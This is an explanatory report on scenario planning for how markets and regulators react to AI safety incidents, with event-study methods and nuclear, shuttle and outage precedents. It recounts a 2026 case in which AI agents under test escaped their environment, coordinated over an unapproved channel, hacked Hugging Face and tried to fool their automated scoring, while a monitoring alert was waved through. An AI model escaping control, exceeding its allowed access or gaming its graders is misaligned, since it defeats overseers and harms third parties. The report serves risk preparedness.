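# Scenario planning for financial and regulatory reactions to AI safety incidents

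## Serious AI incidents and the purpose of scenario planning

Scenario planning is a method of preparing for events that nobody can predict reliably. Planners describe one plausible course of events in detail, then work out who would do what and at what cost. The American strategist Herman Kahn popularised the method in the 1950s, the oil company Shell brought it into business, and banks, insurers and governments now use it for pandemics, floods and cyberattacks. For artificial intelligence (AI), planners ask how investors, officials and the public would react if an AI system caused serious harm, or nearly did, in public view.

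### What counts as an incident

An AI safety incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or misuse causes or nearly causes serious harm. *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, The Future Society's record of a closed meeting of 36 experts in London in December 2025, lists four other definitions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses "AI incident" only when harm has occurred and "AI hazard" when it plausibly could. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, also includes near misses and unverified allegations. Under the European Union's AI Act, a "serious incident" means death or serious injury to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. "Critical safety incidents" under SB 53, California's law on the most capable models, include cases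 where a model evades its developer's control.

The experts in London disagreed about whether the definition should include near misses, deliberate misuse of a system that works as designed, and gradual harms such as job losses. Regulators miss early warnings if the definition is too narrow and receive too many trivial reports if it is too broad. The choice is easier for a study of reactions. Near misses and misuse belong in the definition because investors and legislators respond to them. Gradual harms do not, because there is no particular day on which share prices could move or ministers could respond.

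Three triggers deserve separate treatment, because they raise different questions about blame and about what happens next.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts in ways its operators did not intend and cannot promptly stop. Suspicion then falls on the developer, and probably also on its competitors, because they build their systems in similar ways. Since nobody can say with confidence that the fault is gone, demands to pause the technology are more likely than after an ordinary breakdown.

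An AI-enabled attack is a deliberate attack by people who use AI to carry it out or increase its scale. The Future Society noted, for example, that state-sponsored hackers began using AI tools in late 2025 to run espionage campaigns autonomously. Because the culprits are human, police and intelligence agencies lead the response. Blame is divided among the attackers, the company whose AI they used, and the victim, whose defences may have been poor.

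The remaining trigger is the accidental failure of a widely used AI service. For example, a faulty update could make a popular model return wrong answers for a day while thousands of banks, clinics and shops rely on it. The event would resemble a power cut, with no attacker and no model acting against its instructions. Many firms would suffer losses at once, which matters a great deal to insurers, but alarm should fade once the service works again. The question of whether too many firms depend on one supplier would remain.

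These are expectations about typical reactions. In a real case, the public may not know for days which trigger has occurred, as happened in July 2026.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Hugging Face runs a large online library where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced that someone had broken into part of its production systems. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had run the intrusion from end to end. It did not know which model powered the agents. It had told law enforcement, and it referred throughout the disclosure to an "attacker".

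Anyone reading this would have classed the event as an AI-enabled attack. Five days later OpenAI (2026), the developer of ChatGPT, announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well several models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off, and the agents had left a test environment that should have kept them off the open internet. OpenAI called this "an unprecedented cyber incident". The apparent attack by unknown criminals was in fact a loss of control at one of the world's best-known companies. The wider public had no hint that an AI laboratory was involved, but Hugging Face had suspected a leading one because the agent was so sophisticated, according to its co-founder, Clément Delangue (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026).

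The attack ran from 9 to 13 July, according to the timeline in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents, most of which failed. The agents still ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's later technical report, as cited in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

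Nolan (2026), in *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer*, confirmed that the agents also got into software that a customer of Modal Labs, a New York cloud company, was running there, but did not breach Modal's own platform. OpenAI counted four accounts that its agents had entered, each on a different outside service. The agents also reached deep into OpenAI's own network, where they could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI said that its customers' data and its products were unaffected.

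Much of the information most important to planners became public only on 26 August, when OpenAI published a 37-page technical report and two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis. Forlini (2026) summarised both in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI did not know of the breach for about a week. On 17 July it even wrote to Hugging Face as a worried customer, asking whether the intruder had touched its data. An internal alert came on 19 July, and a day later OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. METR and Redwood identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages over an unapproved channel, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

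The explanation of the agents' behaviour changed too. In July OpenAI had said the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers and were trying to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI added in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its scoring did not include the check the agents were trying to defeat, so the intrusion would not have raised their scores.

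Sabin reported that one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents using the unapproved channel in late May, and that a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI has since described the incident as a "warning shot", meaning an event that shows a danger clearly without causing a catastrophe. It paused part of its training of new models, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

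In the weeks after the July incident, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, Sabin reported. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI officials had told the state they had lost control of agents more than 80 times in tests (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). This is one side's account, and the count may mix trivial episodes with grave ones. In its reply to the Associated Press, OpenAI did not dispute the general problem but objected that the state had singled it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Newsday, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

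The case easily meets the AI Incident Database's criteria and seems to meet California's, since the models evaded their developer's control. Whether it meets the European definition is doubtful, because nobody died and Hugging Face could rebuild the machines it had lost. Yet it led to investigations, a lawsuit and a costly halt to research, so planners have a fair reason not to base what they prepare for on the size of the physical harm.

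### Scenarios, forecasts, stress tests and tabletop exercises

Nusca (2026), in *OpenAI: Our models accidentally compromised Hugging Face*, put the July incident among "just a handful" of recorded attacks by AI agents acting on their own. Motor insurers can price policies using data from millions of past accidents. With so few AI attacks, estimates of how often they will happen are weak, so preparation has to rest on something other than those estimates.

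A scenario is a description of an internally consistent course of events, used for planning. The simplest way to make one is to change a single fact in a real case. Forlini mentioned a bank or a hospital as a worse target, and a planner might write: "On a Friday in March, agents under test at an AI developer break into a company that processes card payments. The company shuts its systems for three days. The developer admits its part on the Monday." Nobody expects exactly this to happen, and each added detail makes it less probable. Planners include the details anyway because they force people to make decisions, such as who tells the shops and whether the developer has to switch off the same model for its other customers.

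A forecast is a statement about what will happen, usually with a probability and a date: "There is a 5 per cent chance that an AI agent will interrupt a national payment system before the end of 2027." Over time, events can show that a forecaster's probabilities are too high or too low. A scenario cannot be tested this way, but users can fairly criticise it if it contradicts itself or left them unprepared.

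A stress test is a calculation of what a given severe scenario would do to a firm or a financial system. A bank could take the payment story, assume that shares in AI companies fall by 40 per cent and that some borrowers who build data centres stop paying, and add up its losses. Suppose its capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, falls from 14 to 11 per cent of its loans and investments, weighted by risk. If it needs 10 per cent to satisfy the authorities, it passes. (All these figures are invented.)

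In a tabletop exercise, officials or managers talk through their decisions as a scenario unfolds. People from a finance ministry, a central bank and the payment company might spend a morning together while a moderator gives them news in stages, some of it wrong. The exercise produces a list of problems rather than a numerical estimate. For example, participants may discover that two agencies each expected the other to call the developer.

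With any of these methods, a script in which everyone knows the cause on the first day would be too easy. In the July incident, people suspected the wrong kind of culprit for five days, and a full account did not appear for almost six weeks.

### The chain of reactions

The reaction to an incident can be set out as a chain of seven links:

1. The incident itself, which may run for days before anyone notices.
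2. Disclosure, by the developer, a victim, a journalist or a government.
3. Repricing, as investors change their view of what companies are worth and buy or sell shares and bonds.
4. Spread through finance. Losses reach lenders, funds and insurers, and forced selling can make them larger than the original shock, a process known as amplification.
5. Official measures under existing powers, from a subpoena to an order that suspends a service.
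6. Legislation.
7. Public behaviour: whether people stop using AI products, protest, change how they vote, or lose interest.

This order is an aid to thinking, and real events do not follow it. Two members of the US Congress introduced a bill naming the July incident two days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. That was almost five weeks before the technical reports. Nolan reported that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter on 28 July calling for a deliberate slowing of automated AI development.

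The links also act on one another, and the clearest case is the way investors price a law that does not yet exist. A share is a claim on a company's future profits. Its price therefore falls after an incident for at least two reasons: the direct damage, and the greater chance of a costly law. In simple form,

fall in value = D + (p₁ − p₀) × R

where D is the direct cost to the company, p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities that investors give to the law before and after the incident, and R is the value the company would lose if the law passed. Take a developer worth $1,000 billion whose agents cause damage that will cost it $2 billion. Investors had given a strict licensing law a 5 per cent chance and now give it 25 per cent, and the law would cost the company $150 billion. The expected fall is 2 + 0.20 × 150, or $32 billion. The figures are made up, but the proportion is instructive: $30 billion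 of the fall comes from politics, so a drop of sixteen times the damage need not be panic. It also means that nobody can read the harm done by an incident straight off a share price.

Later steps in the chain also affect earlier ones. A steep market fall puts pressure on ministers to act, and their first statements change p₁ again. Losing customers reduces the company's profits, which moves the price a second time. The Future Society's experts observed that companies that report an incident risk reputational damage, legal liability and regulatory scrutiny. A company that expects harsh treatment therefore has a motive to say little, even though withholding information can make the treatment harsher. California's complaint against OpenAI covers both the intrusion and what the company allegedly withheld from investigators afterwards.

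### Who reacts, and whose shares can move

The chain starts with frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, and the firms that use their models or supply their chips and data centres. Investors, banks and insurers bear the financial losses. Supervisors are the public bodies, often including the central bank, that oversee the soundness of banks, insurers or markets. Few of them have direct authority over an AI developer. In the July case, the first official moves in the United States came from outside financial supervision. Hugging Face reported the attack to the FBI, and Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August. Legislators, courts and outside investigators such as METR get involved later, while the public is involved throughout as customers, savers and voters.

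The repricing link depends on which developers have publicly traded shares. Meta, Microsoft and Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, are all listed. SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, went public in June 2026 and raised $75 billion, then a record. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion and began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Its offer price of $83 a share valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Krudy, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, 2026). Anthropic set aside up to a fifth of the offering for individual investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026), so a fall in its share price would directly affect some households.

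OpenAI also took a first step toward an IPO on 8 June, when it filed confidential paperwork with the US securities regulator (AsiaOne, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). It appears to have still been private at the beginning of December, and Hugging Face is private too. So in July, neither OpenAI, which lost control, nor Hugging Face, the main victim, had a share price that could fall. Investors who wanted to act on the news had to trade shares in other companies, such as Microsoft, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. If the same thing happened at Anthropic today, its share price would start to react within minutes.

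## How share prices have reacted to technology accidents

A company's share price can fall on the day of an accident for unrelated reasons, such as a market-wide drop caused by a war or a change in interest rates. To isolate the accident's effect, economists use an event study, a statistical estimate of how much a piece of news moved share prices. *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) explains how to build one from ordinary market data. Researchers have used the method to study reactor accidents, the loss of a space shuttle, data breaches and bankruptcies. These cases provide decades of evidence on how investors react when a technology fails in public, although no AI incident will repeat them exactly.

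### How an event study works

The researcher first fixes the event date, which is the day investors learned of the accident, not the day it happened. Ekkayokkaya (2023), in *Event study methods in corporate governance studies*, recommends taking great care at this step and keeping the event window, the period over which the researcher measures the reaction, as short as possible. For the July 2026 incident, for example, a study dated to Hugging Face's disclosure would measure the reaction to an attack by unknown criminals, while one dated to OpenAI's admission five days later would measure the reaction to a loss of control.

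Next comes the estimation window, a stretch of ordinary trading before the event. It typically covers 120 to 250 trading days, according to *Foundations*, a set of course notes on the method. From those days the researcher estimates how the share normally moves with the market:

R = a + bRm + e

R is the share's return (its percentage change in value) on a given day, and Rm is the return of the whole market. The share's sensitivity to the market is b, usually called beta. If b is 1.5, the share tends to move 1.5 per cent when the market moves 1 per cent. The share's average daily drift is a, which is normally close to zero. The remainder, e, is the part of the return that market movements do not explain.

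On the event day, e is the abnormal return. Take a share with a b of 1.5 and an a of zero that falls 8 per cent on a day when the market falls 1 per cent. The model predicts a fall of 1.5 per cent, so the abnormal return is −8 − (−1.5), or −6.5 per cent. Adding up the abnormal returns over several days gives the cumulative abnormal return. With invented figures for the two days that follow:

| Day | Market | Share | Predicted | Abnormal return | Cumulative |
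|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0% | −8.0% | −1.5% | −6.5% | −6.5% |
| 2 | +1.0% | +1.0% | +1.5% | −0.5% | −7.0% |
| 3 | 0.0% | +3.0% | 0.0% | +3.0% | −4.0% |

On day 2 the share rose and its abnormal return was still negative, because it should have risen further.

The last step is a significance test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a return this large. Suppose e had a standard deviation, a measure of its usual spread, of 2 per cent in the estimation window. The first day's abnormal return is 6.5 ÷ 2 = 3.25 times that spread. By convention, anything beyond about 1.96 is significant at the 5 per cent level, meaning that chance would produce it less than one time in twenty. Over three days the spread grows with the square root of the number of days, to 2 × √3, or about 3.5 per cent. The cumulative return of −4 per cent is only 1.2 times that, so it fails the test.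 The accident may well have cost the company 4 per cent of its value, but over three days a loss of that size is too small to distinguish from noise. A strict test also widens the spread slightly because a and b are estimates, but with 200 days of data the correction is tiny. *Normal return models*, from the same course, gives the full formula.

The method assumes that prices absorb public news quickly. Even if they do, an abnormal return only measures how a price moved relative to a benchmark. The textbook chapter *Event Studies* points out that attributing that movement to the event requires further assumptions, above all that nothing else important happened to the company at the same time.

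The method also understates the damage when the event itself moves the market, because it subtracts the market's movement. This weakness matters more for AI than for most industries. On 15 March 2011, after explosions at the Fukushima nuclear plant, Japan's Nikkei share index dropped 10.6 per cent, according to Asia Research News. An event study of Japanese electricity companies removes most of that fall. If AI companies make up 40 per cent of a share index and all fall 10 per cent after an incident, while other shares don't move, the index falls 4 per cent. For an AI company with a b of 1.5, the model then predicts a fall of 6 per cent, so the abnormal return is only −4 per cent, although the incident caused the full 10 per cent fall.

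### Why competitors' shares can fall or rise

An accident at one company can also move its competitors' share prices. Economists call it contagion when competitors' shares fall because investors suspect the same weakness in them or expect new rules for everyone, and a competitive effect when those shares rise because investors expect customers to switch to them. Both effects can occur at once, and the change in share price reflects only the net effect. If investors expect a rival to gain 3 per cent in value from new customers and lose 8 per cent from a stricter law, its shares will fall by about 5 per cent.

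The classic measurements come from bankruptcies. In *Contagion and Competitive Intraindustry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements*, Lang and Stulz (1992) found that a bankruptcy announcement lowered the combined value of the bankrupt company's competitors by 1 per cent on average. The fall was larger in industries where companies had heavy debts and in those where their shares usually moved together. Debt magnifies shareholders' losses. If a company owns assets worth $100 million and owes $60 million, a 2 per cent fall in the value of its assets takes $2 million from the shareholders' $40 million, a loss of 5 per cent.

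According to *Industry contagion in loan spreads*, Lang and Stulz also found evidence that competitors can benefit from a bankruptcy where a few companies dominate an industry. The later study itself found that companies paid significantly higher interest on new loans in the two years around a competitor's bankruptcy, though the increase was smaller in concentrated industries. Cheng and McDonald's *Industry structure and ripple effects of bankruptcy announcements* compared two industries with very different structures and found that surviving airlines' shares rose when an airline went bankrupt, while surviving railroads' shares fell when a railroad did.

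Frontier AI developers meet the conditions for both contagion and competitive gains. Competitive gains are favoured because a handful of companies lead the field, but these companies also build their systems in similar ways and investors tend to trade their shares as a group, which makes contagion more likely. A bankruptcy may remove a competitor for good, whereas most accidents leave the company in business, so rivals would probably have fewer customers to win after an AI incident than after a bankruptcy. Contagion therefore seems the better guess after a loss of control, though a competitive gain is more plausible after an ordinary breakdown.

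### When every company shares the same date

Most event studies average over many companies whose news arrived on different days, so the effects of unrelated events cancel out. After an industrial accident, all the companies face the same news on the same day, so a simple test can be badly wrong.

The reason is that shares in one industry also move together for causes that the market model misses, such as the price of gas. For N companies whose unexplained movements each have a standard deviation s and an average correlation r, the variance of their average is

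(s² ÷ N) × [1 + (N − 1)r]

A simple test assumes that the correlation r is zero. Ferstl, Utz and Wimmer (2012), in *The Effect of the Japan 2011 Disaster on Nuclear and Alternative Energy*, measured it at 0.72 for nine Japanese nuclear utilities. The term in square brackets is then 6.76, so the true standard error is √6.76, or 2.6, times what the simple test assumes. The nine companies carry about as much information as 1.3 independent ones. A researcher who ignored the correlation would often find statistically significant effects where none exist.

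To get around this problem, Ferstl and colleagues estimated all the companies in a country together and compared the result with 100,000 artificial samples drawn from the model's actual errors. *How Policy Changes Affect Shareholder Wealth* (Betzer, Doumet and Rinne, 2011), which covers the same disaster, also uses a test that allows for errors that move together. Any future study of listed AI companies will need similar precautions and will have even fewer companies to work with.

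### Blame: the Challenger explosion

The space shuttle Challenger exploded at 11:39 a.m. on 28 January 1986, and the news reached the Dow Jones wire eight minutes later. Four listed companies had built or serviced the main parts: Morton Thiokol (the booster rockets), Rockwell, Lockheed and Martin Marietta. Nobody had announced a cause, and newspapers expected the inquiry to take months.

Maloney and Mulherin (2003), in *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, reconstructed the trading minute by minute. All four shares came under pressure at once. Rockwell and Lockheed lost 5 to 6 per cent within twenty minutes, and Martin Marietta was down 8.5 per cent soon after noon. So many people wanted to sell Morton Thiokol that the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in it at 11:52. By the evening the other three had recovered much of the ground and closed 2 to 3 per cent lower.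 Morton Thiokol closed down 11.86 per cent, more than six times its usual daily spread. (The benchmark here was each share's own average over the previous three months. The Dow Jones index rose 1.1 per cent that day, so a market model would probably show slightly larger losses.)

In June 1986 a presidential commission blamed the Challenger disaster on the seals in Morton Thiokol's boosters. Investors had singled out the company by marking down its shares more than four months earlier, about two weeks before the physicist Richard Feynman showed in public that the seals stiffened in the cold.

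Could the fall simply reflect how much each company depended on the shuttle? Morton Thiokol did earn more of its sales from NASA, the American space agency: 18 per cent, against 9 to 12 per cent for the others. Maloney and Mulherin calculated that this difference would justify a fall of about 4.5 per cent, well short of the actual one. They also compared the $200 million that the company lost in market value with what the accident later cost it:

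- $7 million in settlements with the astronauts' families
- $10 million forfeited to NASA
- about $40 million in profit forgone on repair work
- about $150 million in profit on a contract for which the company stopped bidding

The sum is close to $200 million, but its largest item is based on an assumed profit rate of 10 per cent, with no adjustment for the years that would have passed before the money arrived. The match is partly luck. The identification of the culprit may be partly luck too, since a random choice among four companies is right a quarter of the time.

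The source of the information is still unknown. Engineers at Morton Thiokol had known about the seals for at least a year, and some of them recommended a delay on the morning of the launch. Maloney and Mulherin found no sales that day in the records of trades by company insiders, but junior staff did not have to report their trades. Staff at AI developers can also know about problems early. Some of OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs weeks before its agents reached Hugging Face, and at a listed developer such knowledge could affect the share price before any official explanation.

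The rest of the Challenger case applies less well to AI. Investors could rule out three of the four contractors because the shuttle's parts were separate and only one had failed. After a loss of control, an AI developer's competitors cannot easily show that their own models lack the fault. President Reagan also reduced the risk to all four contractors by promising, on the day of the explosion, that space exploration would continue. Even so, *Catastrophic events, contagion, and stock market efficiency* (Frederick, Blose and colleagues, 1996) found a significantly negative average abnormal return among NASA contractors that day, so some contagion occurred. Over the next two months, Lockheed, Rockwell and Martin Marietta matched or beat the market, while Morton Thiokol did not make up its loss.

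### Continuing costs: Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor overheated and damaged its core at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, owned by General Public Utilities (GPU). Within six weeks GPU had cut its dividend and was warning shareholders that it could go bankrupt without government help.

Chen, Linke and Zumwalt (1983), in *An Event-Time Analysis of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident*, compared GPU's weekly returns with those of 17 utilities that ran their own reactors and 28 with no nuclear interests, from 60 weeks before the accident to 60 weeks after it. GPU's cumulative abnormal return fell to −121.6 per cent after a year and was −86.8 per cent at the end of the study period. The figure can fall below −100 per cent because it is a sum of weekly percentages. A share that loses 10 per cent a week for thirteen weeks has a total of −130 per cent on this measure but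 keeps about a quarter of its price. Cumulative abnormal returns for the two groups of other utilities fluctuated around zero.

GPU's share price declined slowly because the accident kept adding to the company's costs. GPU came close to a financial crisis as it bought expensive electricity from elsewhere to keep its customers supplied, according to GAO's *Three Mile Island*, a report by the audit office of the US Congress. By 1983 the clean-up alone was estimated to cost $975 million.

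Chen and colleagues then cast doubt on their own result. They had calculated the cumulative figure as if GPU's b stayed the same, but it rose from 0.44 to 0.86 after the accident. When they allowed for a change in b and for returns that depend on the previous week's, GPU's abnormal return was no longer statistically significant. Shareholders may still have lost money, because GPU's returns had become too noisy for the test to rule it out. The standard deviation of its weekly returns had jumped from 1.8 to 7.9 per cent, which adds up to a spread of about 60 per cent over 60 weeks. Even a loss of 86.8 per cent is less than one and a half times that spread. A slow loss is very hard to prove because it has to be measured over a long window, and the noise builds up over that time.

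Studies with other designs did find contagion. *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island* (Bowen, Castanias and Daley, 1983) used daily returns and found significant losses among American utilities, especially those with reactors or plans to build them, according to Ferstl and colleagues' review of earlier work. According to the same review, Hill and Schneeweis found in monthly data that nuclear utilities lost value in the month of the accident and the month after, while other utilities' losses were not significant. These findings are compatible with Chen's flat lines, because a dip of a few per cent that is clear over several days is hard to see in 60 weeks of ordinary fluctuation.

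*Investigation into the risk perceptions of investors* notes that the nuclear regulator had ordered five other plants to shut for safety checks on 15 March, two weeks before the accident. Investors may therefore have already been nervous about reactors, and a study with a long window cannot fully separate the order's effect on share prices from the accident's.

Lenders also reacted to the Three Mile Island accident. Barrett, Heuson and Kolb (cited in the review by Ferstl and colleagues) found that investors demanded more interest on the bonds of all American electric utilities, especially those with reactors. By contrast, Davidson and Thornton (1985), in *The Effect of Three Mile Island on Stock Returns*, found no significant loss among members of American Nuclear Insurers, a group that covered nuclear plants.

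An AI developer that had to withdraw its main model would lose the income from it while still owing rent on data centres and interest on loans, just as the utility GPU had to keep supplying electricity without its reactor. How far the developer's shares slowly fell would depend on how long the withdrawal lasted, which nobody would know on the first day. The developer would be more fragile than GPU because its customers could leave, whereas GPU was a regulated company with a local monopoly.

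### Expected regulation: Fukushima

An earthquake and tsunami struck Japan on Friday 11 March 2011 and cut off the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. A hydrogen explosion followed on Saturday. The German government had extended the lives of the country's reactors three months earlier, but on Monday afternoon it announced that it would immediately shut almost half of them for safety checks. Other governments reacted differently to the same accident, which makes the case unusually good for studying how investors price regulation.

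Ferstl and colleagues estimated normal returns from the three years before the disaster, using a model that accounts for the market's return, company size and share price relative to book value. They then measured cumulative abnormal returns for companies that ran nuclear plants, separately for the week after the disaster and for the four weeks after that.

| Country | 14–18 March | 21 March–15 April | Government policy in those weeks |
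|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | −9.9% | −15.3% | No immediate change |
| Germany | −6.4% | +1.2% | Seven of 17 reactors shut |
| France | −6.3% | +3.7% | No change |
| United States | −3.2% | +1.3% | Safety review, no change |

The Japanese losses were highly statistically significant in both periods. In the first week, the German and French losses only just met the loosest conventional threshold for significance, and the American loss did not meet it.

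Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), which owned the plant, dominates the Japanese average, with abnormal returns of −22, −21, −27 and −13 per cent on four successive days. Without TEPCO, the average is −3.0 per cent for the first week, which is still significant, and −8.9 per cent for the following four weeks, which is not. *The effect of the Fukushima nuclear accident on stock prices* provides a cleaner comparison within Japan. Among utilities that the accident had not damaged, shares in those with nuclear plants fell more sharply than shares in those without, so investors had revised their view of nuclear power as well as of TEPCO.

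Betzer and colleagues focused on the German decision. On 14 March the three listed German nuclear and conventional power companies had an average abnormal return of −3.3 per cent, while 35 renewable energy companies gained 11.6 per cent. After 20 trading days the figures were −3.5 and +17.9 per cent. By then the power companies had lost about €2.1 billion in value and the renewable companies, which were small, had gained €1.9 billion, so most of the loss was a transfer from one group of shareholders to another.

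The same study found that shares in Swiss power companies lost 16 per cent over the 20 days, after the Swiss government stopped plans for three new reactors. Shares in Austrian companies, which had no reactors and could expect to sell electricity at higher prices, gained 15.7 per cent. Italian companies also had no reactors, but their shares hardly moved. The study found no effect on American power companies' shares.

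This is good but not conclusive evidence that expected policy drives the reaction. The German announcement came at five past four on the first trading day after the explosion, so that day's returns reflect news of both the accident and the decision. French companies lost 5.6 per cent over the 20 days although their government continued to support nuclear power. Investors may have feared a change of policy that never came, or they may have expected higher safety costs whatever the government did. The estimates also do not agree exactly. For the same Monday, Ferstl and colleagues put the average German loss at 4.7 per cent, using two companies and a different model.

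Germany's announcement pushed p₁, the probability that investors give to a costly law in the previous section's equation, close to certainty in one afternoon. The Fukushima case suggests that an AI incident in one country could hurt developers most in whichever country acts first, even if that country suffered no harm. The comparison is weaker for companies that sell worldwide, because a German reactor serves German customers, while a rule in California or Brussels affects an AI developer's business far beyond those places. The American developers that dominate the industry would also have fewer unaffected rivals abroad.

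An accident in one country can also lower share prices in another. American electric utilities lost value in the 20 days after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster in the Soviet Union, and nuclear utilities lost more than the rest, according to a study by Fields and Janjigian that Ferstl and colleagues summarise. This happened even though American utilities did not use the Soviet type of reactor.

### Data breaches and the CrowdStrike outage

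Most failures of digital technology cost shareholders far less than a bankruptcy does. *Effects of advertising and R&D on spillovers from a rival's bankruptcy* (2023) collects average share-price falls from earlier research. Two studies of data breaches found falls of 0.78 and 0.29 per cent, and four studies of product recalls found falls of between 0.36 and 0.69 per cent. Shares in companies that went bankrupt fell by more than 20 per cent.

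These averages help correct for the nuclear cases, which researchers chose because they were disasters. But they mostly reflect routine breaches, which involve a limited number of records and a repair that the company understands. Investors would probably treat an AI-enabled theft of customer data at an ordinary company like any other breach, unless the method suggested that many more companies were vulnerable to it. Even a small percentage fall can be a large sum at a very large company. At Anthropic's offer price, which values it at $1.5 trillion, a fall of 0.78 per cent would be almost $12 billion.

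The nearest precedent for the failure of a widely used AI service is the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs at the core of its customers' operating systems. A faulty update crashed millions of Windows machines around the world, and airlines, hospitals and banks cancelled or delayed services. CrowdStrike's shares fell sharply over the next two weeks, while those of a competitor, SentinelOne, rose on the day of the outage. Within a year, CrowdStrike's share price was above its level before the outage.

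This recovery is unsurprising, because CrowdStrike identified the fault within hours and issued a correction, there was no attacker, and no government moved to restrict security software. But the share price alone does not show the abnormal return, which excludes the effect of general market movements. Technology shares in general fell in early August 2024 and rose strongly afterwards, so the market accounts for part of both the drop and the recovery. The outage could still have caused a lasting loss despite the full recovery in price, if the shares would otherwise have risen further.

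An AI service could fail in the same way and be harder to repair. A software company can withdraw a bad update and restore the previous version. An AI developer can also go back to an older model, but this wouldn't make the service safe if the older model had the same dangerous behaviour and nobody had noticed it. In that case, investors would treat the event less like the CrowdStrike outage and more like a reactor accident.

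### Why some losses lasted

The shares of Morton Thiokol, GPU and TEPCO did not recover within the periods studied. Each company was blamed for its accident and faced costs that continued long afterwards. TEPCO's shares show how much those continuing costs matter. Ferstl and colleagues found that TEPCO had an abnormal return of +11.4 per cent on 13 April 2011, when news came that the government would cap its liability and might ask other utilities to share the cost of compensation. The other eight nuclear utilities in the sample fell by between 2.1 and 4.2 per cent that day. Investors had learned who might pay for the accident, although the accident itself had not changed. If a government made all frontier developers contribute to a compensation fund, the shares of careful developers could fall a second time weeks after the incident.

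Aktar (2005), in *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island Nuclear Accidents*, found that shares lost more value in utilities that were already in trouble with the nuclear regulator and in those with reactors near cities. Ferstl and colleagues report that the finding about cities held only for Three Mile Island. By analogy, an AI developer has more to lose from a competitor's incident if it is already under investigation or if its models run hospitals and power grids.

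Contagion to other companies' shares was briefest when investors could soon rule out both a shared fault and hostile government action, as with the other shuttle contractors. It lasted longer for the Swiss power companies, whose future the authorities had changed. Nobody can say how much blame, cost and regulation each contributed, because there were so few accidents and the three so often came together. The event windows are also short, and twenty trading days after Fukushima the German parliament had not yet voted on the law that set a final date for nuclear power.

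The type of company may matter as much as the type of accident. Before Three Mile Island, American utilities were steady shares with a beta of about 0.35. Investors value AI developers mainly for profits they hope for years from now, so a small change in expected regulation can move the share price a lot. Their shares also fluctuate more on ordinary days. If a developer's unexplained daily movement has a standard deviation of 4 per cent, a one-day abnormal return must exceed about 8 per cent to be statistically significant by the usual test. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, a $100 billion loss caused by an accident would fall short of that threshold. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, unlike Anthropic, earn most of their money from products other than AI, which would cushion them, much as Morton Thiokol's other businesses sustained it after the Challenger disaster.

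## How markets have reacted to AI news since 2025

AI news has moved share prices sharply several times since January 2025. The news ranged from a cheap rival product to an election result, so comparing the reactions can help planners judge what investors fear most. The figures below use three American share indices: the S&P 500, which covers about 500 large companies; the Dow Jones, which covers 30 well-known ones; and the Nasdaq Composite, which covers thousands of companies and leans heavily towards technology. All the figures are raw movements except the February one, which is an abnormal return.

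| Date | Kind of news | What happened | Share prices | Other news at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2025 | Competition | Investors reacted to DeepSeek's cheap R1 model | Nvidia −17%, Nasdaq −3.1% | Interest-rate meeting and large technology companies' results due that week |
| 23–25 February 2026 | New capability | Anthropic promoted AI for modernising old business software | −6.4% for eight companies that maintain such software | Other AI product launches |
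| 16–21 July 2026 | Safety incident | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | No detectable effect | War and oil prices |
| 14 September 2026 | Warnings | Heads of AI companies spoke of serious danger | S&P 500 −0.48%, Nasdaq −0.56% | Oil, bond yields, expected rise in interest rates |
| 5 November 2026 | Expected policy | Investors weighed the results of the US midterm elections | Dow −3.4%, S&P 500 −4.4%, Nasdaq −5.5% | Weak results from chip companies |

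### Competition: DeepSeek, January 2025

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 came close to the best American models at reasoning, and DeepSeek reported far lower training costs. If good models needed fewer chips, Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, stood to lose sales. American investors reacted on 27 January, when Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent and the company lost almost $600 billion in value, then a record for a single day. The shares rose almost 9 per cent the next day.

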